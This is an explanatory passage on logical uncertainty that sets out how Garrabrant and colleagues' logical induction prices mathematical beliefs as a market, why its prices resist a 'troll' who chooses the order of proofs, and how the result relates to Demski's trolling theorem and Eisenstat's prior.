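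In the discussion, a reader suggested that the difficulty is knowing why the speaker said something, since in the worst case the reason depends on everything the speaker will ever say. Demski thought this was reasonable. The original post gave no practical example, but a later reply, *The Impossibility of Rationally Analyzing Partisan News*, uses slanted journalism. A commenter on that reply pointed out that readers can often check the court ruling or scientific paper themselves, and asked for a mathematical statement and proof of the supposed impossibility.

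The troll results show why a rich model of the speaker causes trouble. An honest speaker might recite the theorems of PA one after another forever. If the listener gives this positive probability, and is certain that whatever the speaker says is true, it must give at least as much probability to all the theorems being true together. No computable, coherent prior can assign positive probability to that. Eisenstat's prior stays computable because it allows only one kind of speaker, who draws sentences at random from μ and has zero probability of reciting only theorems forever.

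## How does logical induction avoid the problem, and did the trolling theorem lead to it?

Eisenstat's prior keeps Bayes' rule but changes what the reasoner conditions on. Logical induction, which came out in September 2016, sixteen months before Demski's post on that prior, does not use Bayes' rule to learn from proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market.

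### Beliefs as prices

A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 30% today must buy or sell shares today at 30 cents each.

The reasoner receives theorems from a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing finite set of sentences day by day. The set for day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

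Traders are programs that bet against the reasoner. A trader can use all prices so far, including today's, to decide what to buy and sell. The time it takes to compute its strategy for day n must grow at most polynomially in n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ).

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Nobody knows yet which shares will pay, so a trader's net worth is calculated each day under every way of labeling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all these labelings, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

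Logical induction relaxes the standard set by an older argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose beliefs break those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can always build such a set, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic is safe. A program can meet logical induction's weaker standard because it only has to withstand bookmakers who work in polynomial time, and it may lose a limited amount to each of them.

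The troll's basic move is much less effective in this market. Suppose x and a hidden theorem t both cost 50 cents, and the troll shows x→t. If the two sentences were independent, Bayes' rule would lower x to 33% and raise t to 67%. In the market, the implication means only that a share of t is now worth at least as much as a share of x under every remaining labeling. At 50 cents each, neither price has to move. If x cost more than t, a trader could sell x, buy t and be sure of a profit, but the gap could close because t rises, without x falling.

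Traders also have a reason to buy t. For any list of theorems that a program can generate in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, provided that the deductive process eventually proves them all. So if a troll only delays its hidden theorems, the market will come to price them near $1 before they are proved. Predicting the theorems didn't protect the Bayesian reasoner, because it had to keep its odds above zero while multiplying them by one factor after another, which a logical inductor doesn't have to do.

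### Why a price has to settle

Suppose the price of x keeps falling below 30 cents and then climbing above 70. A trader can buy one share when the price is low and sell it when the price is high. It makes at least 40 cents each time, and it never risks more than the 30 cents it paid for its first share. If the swings continued forever, its profit would grow without limit, and the criterion forbids that. The same argument applies to any two prices, however close together, so the price of every sentence converges.

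This trader's strategy doesn't depend on what x means or which theorems the troll has shown. It must be limited to one share, however. If the trader bought 10 shares at one low, 100 at the next and 1,000 at the one after, its possible losses would grow, and it would no longer count as exploiting the market.

Sentences about the market itself create a complication. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, the reasoner would lose money to them at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that between a price where a trader buys and a price where it sells, there is always one where it does neither. The swing trader has to start buying at 40 cents and reach a full share at 30, then sell gradually between 60 and 70. It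 still makes at least 20 cents per cycle.

A different trader stops the price of an undecidable sentence from sinking to zero. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, so it never spends more than $1 in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares. No theorem ever rules out the sentence, so some labeling would always make all of those shares pay out. The limiting price of an undecidable sentence is therefore above 0, and by a similar argument it is below 1.

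### A troll that watches the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Any order of theorems that a program can produce is a deductive process, so there is an inductor whose prices converge under that order. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the result allows a different inductor for each order, while a troll can look at today's prices before picking tomorrow's theorem.

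The construction in the paper is stronger than the statement. It is a single program that takes the theorems as input and does the following on day n:

1. It takes the first n traders from a fixed list of all polynomial-time traders and scales down their bets so that, given the theorems so far, none can lose more than its budget.
2. It combines them into one fund, with smaller stakes for traders later in the list.
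3. It searches for prices at which the fund gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day under any labeling. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the fund's orders are continuous.

The fund therefore makes less than $1 over all days. If one of its traders could exploit the market, the fund's stake in that trader would eventually earn more than that.

None of these steps uses a theorem from a later day. A troll can read the prices for day n, choose theorems for day n + 1, pass them to the program and wait for the next prices. The troll and the market together are one larger program, and the theorems it produces form a computable, growing sequence of finite sets, which is all that a deductive process has to be. The proof applies to that sequence, so the prices still converge. (The paper doesn't discuss a troll that reacts to prices. This follows from the way it builds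 them.)

The troll couldn't keep the prices swinging forever even if it were a person picking theorems on a whim rather than a program. The construction needs computable input only to make the prices computable, and the argument that no trader exploits them doesn't depend on the input being computable.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The construction limits the number of swings, but the limit is too high to be useful. If the swing trader is in place k on the list, the fund can hold a 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ stake in it. The other traders can cost the fund a total of at most $2, and the fund never makes $1, so the swing trader's profit stays below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. At 20 cents a cycle, that allows roughly 30 × 2ᵏ cycles. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows from their lemmas. Even if the trader were only the thousandth on the list, a troll could cause more than 10³⁰² swings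 before reaching the limit.

The criterion itself is weaker still. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a finite stretch of bad prices can't give a trader unlimited profit. A theorem's price could therefore stay at a tenth of a cent for a very long time.

There is also no general way to know how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin and name a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that breaks the program's bound. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search would find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the price would eventually break the bound for some margin. One of the two searches would always end, but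 no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem.

Although the prices converge, a troll may still be able to influence the final price of an undecidable sentence. Eisenstat's prior reaches the same limit regardless of the order in which the same theorems are proved, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove no similar result for logical induction.

The algorithm is also extremely slow because it finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal that no program can fully implement but that has inspired practical methods.

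Finally, a logical inductor doesn't learn a theorem by conditioning on it. It does have conditional probabilities, calculated by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. But once B is proved, the inductor sets A's next price through a new search for prices at which the fund's trades can gain almost nothing, and that price may differ from the earlier ratio. Demski's program started from the requirement that the two match.

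### The question of influence

The trolling theorem could have led to logical induction, since it was public by May 2016 and the logical induction paper followed in September. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of the logical induction paper, had supplied most of the proof of Theorem 3, which *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes as the seed of its main argument, so he clearly knew about the problem before the later paper came out.

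"Logical Induction" doesn't cite the trolling theorem. The only work it cites with Demski as first author is the 2012 paper on the random-theory prior, which Garrabrant and colleagues credit as an earlier computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit. They also use a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Demski to explain why no algorithm can have every property they would like.

"Logical Induction" lists seventeen desirable properties for a reasoner about mathematics, and resistance to someone who selects the proofs isn't among them. The algorithm was designed to satisfy two, computability and approximate immunity to Dutch books, and ten others were derived from these. Convergence was a consequence of the design. The paper credits the central idea to Ramsey and de Finetti, along with the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells, who had called for weaker Dutch book conditions for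 limited reasoners. Scott Aaronson's work on complexity theory and philosophy helped inspire the polynomial-time limit.

The paper's acknowledgements thank Demski, Eisenstat and Appel, among others, for comments and discussions. Demski and Garrabrant also wrote two other papers on logical uncertainty together that year. So the people involved were in contact and may well have discussed the theorem, but neither the paper nor Demski's post says that it prompted the new approach. Demski later added a note to the trolling post saying that someone had found a way around the result, referring to Eisenstat's prior.

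### Demski's turn away from Bayes' rule

The theorem's effect on Demski's own thinking is better documented. In a June 2016 post, three months before the logical induction paper, Demski cited it as one reason for no longer requiring Bayesian updates on proofs, since a reasoner can defer to what it will believe later. For example, someone about to check a long calculation can decide to trust whatever they believe at the end, without knowing how each line will change their mind. Demski suggested that a reasoner could plan with a very simple prior, as long as that prior trusted a good method of learning from proofs.

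The same post extended the earlier worry about treating having a proof of a sentence as the same thing as the sentence being provable. A GLS-coherent reasoner can imagine its future self having a proof of x while □x is false, so the updates weren't "naturalistic" after all.

Logical inductors turned out to have an approximate version of this trust. In the long run, the probability a logical inductor gives φ, conditional on its own later price for φ being above 95 cents, is at least about 95%. The threshold has to be slightly blurred because φ could be the sentence "the later price of this sentence will be below 50 cents." Given that the price will be 50 cents or more, that sentence is certainly false, so deferring to the later price would be a mistake.

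By February 2018 Demski was treating logical induction as a generalization of Bayesian reasoning. *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes Bayesian updates as a special case of the ways beliefs can change. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns fixed probabilities that are then tested against evidence, whereas a trader in logical induction can change its bets as it computes for longer. The trader earns credit only if it moves the market price in the right direction before other traders do.

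Demski uses this to explain why combinatorialists often look for a formula for a sequence whose definition already determines every term, treating the terms as if they were experimental data. A Bayesian who knows all the consequences of the definition learns nothing from the formula. In a market, a trader who finds the formula can calculate later terms sooner than anyone counting by brute force, and can profit from knowing them first.

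The same post details one of the advantages Bayes' rule still has. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory doesn't explain. When general relativity explained the drift, this counted heavily in the new theory's favor. A Bayesian can treat the theory as if it had been on the list of hypotheses all along, and multiply its prior probability by the probability it gives to everything observed so far. In logical induction, a new trader can't earn anything by betting on the drift, because shares in a known fact already cost $1. Scoring the trader retroactively isn't simple either, since its bets would have changed the prices that other traders were responding to.

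Demski saw some sense in ignoring old evidence, because it may have shaped the search for the theory, but was reluctant to rule out updating on it altogether. Garrabrant and colleagues had claimed only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. Their inductors get better at finding patterns in old data, but "invent" theories by running through every polynomial-time method.

In March 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still called logical induction "the gold standard for logical uncertainty", although it was about Eisenstat's Bayesian alternative. Demski hoped that simple sampling processes like Eisenstat's would eventually have more of logical induction's good properties.

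Two years later a reader questioned whether logical induction really departs from Bayes' rule, since any change of belief can be described as Bayesian by adding an event such as "my beliefs moved in this way" and conditioning on it. Demski agreed, but replied that the event doesn't help a logical inductor calculate its new prices. Those prices must balance all the traders' orders, and often more than one set of prices would do so. The reasoner has no prior probabilities from which to calculate the event's effect, so it has to find the new prices before it can describe the change as an update.
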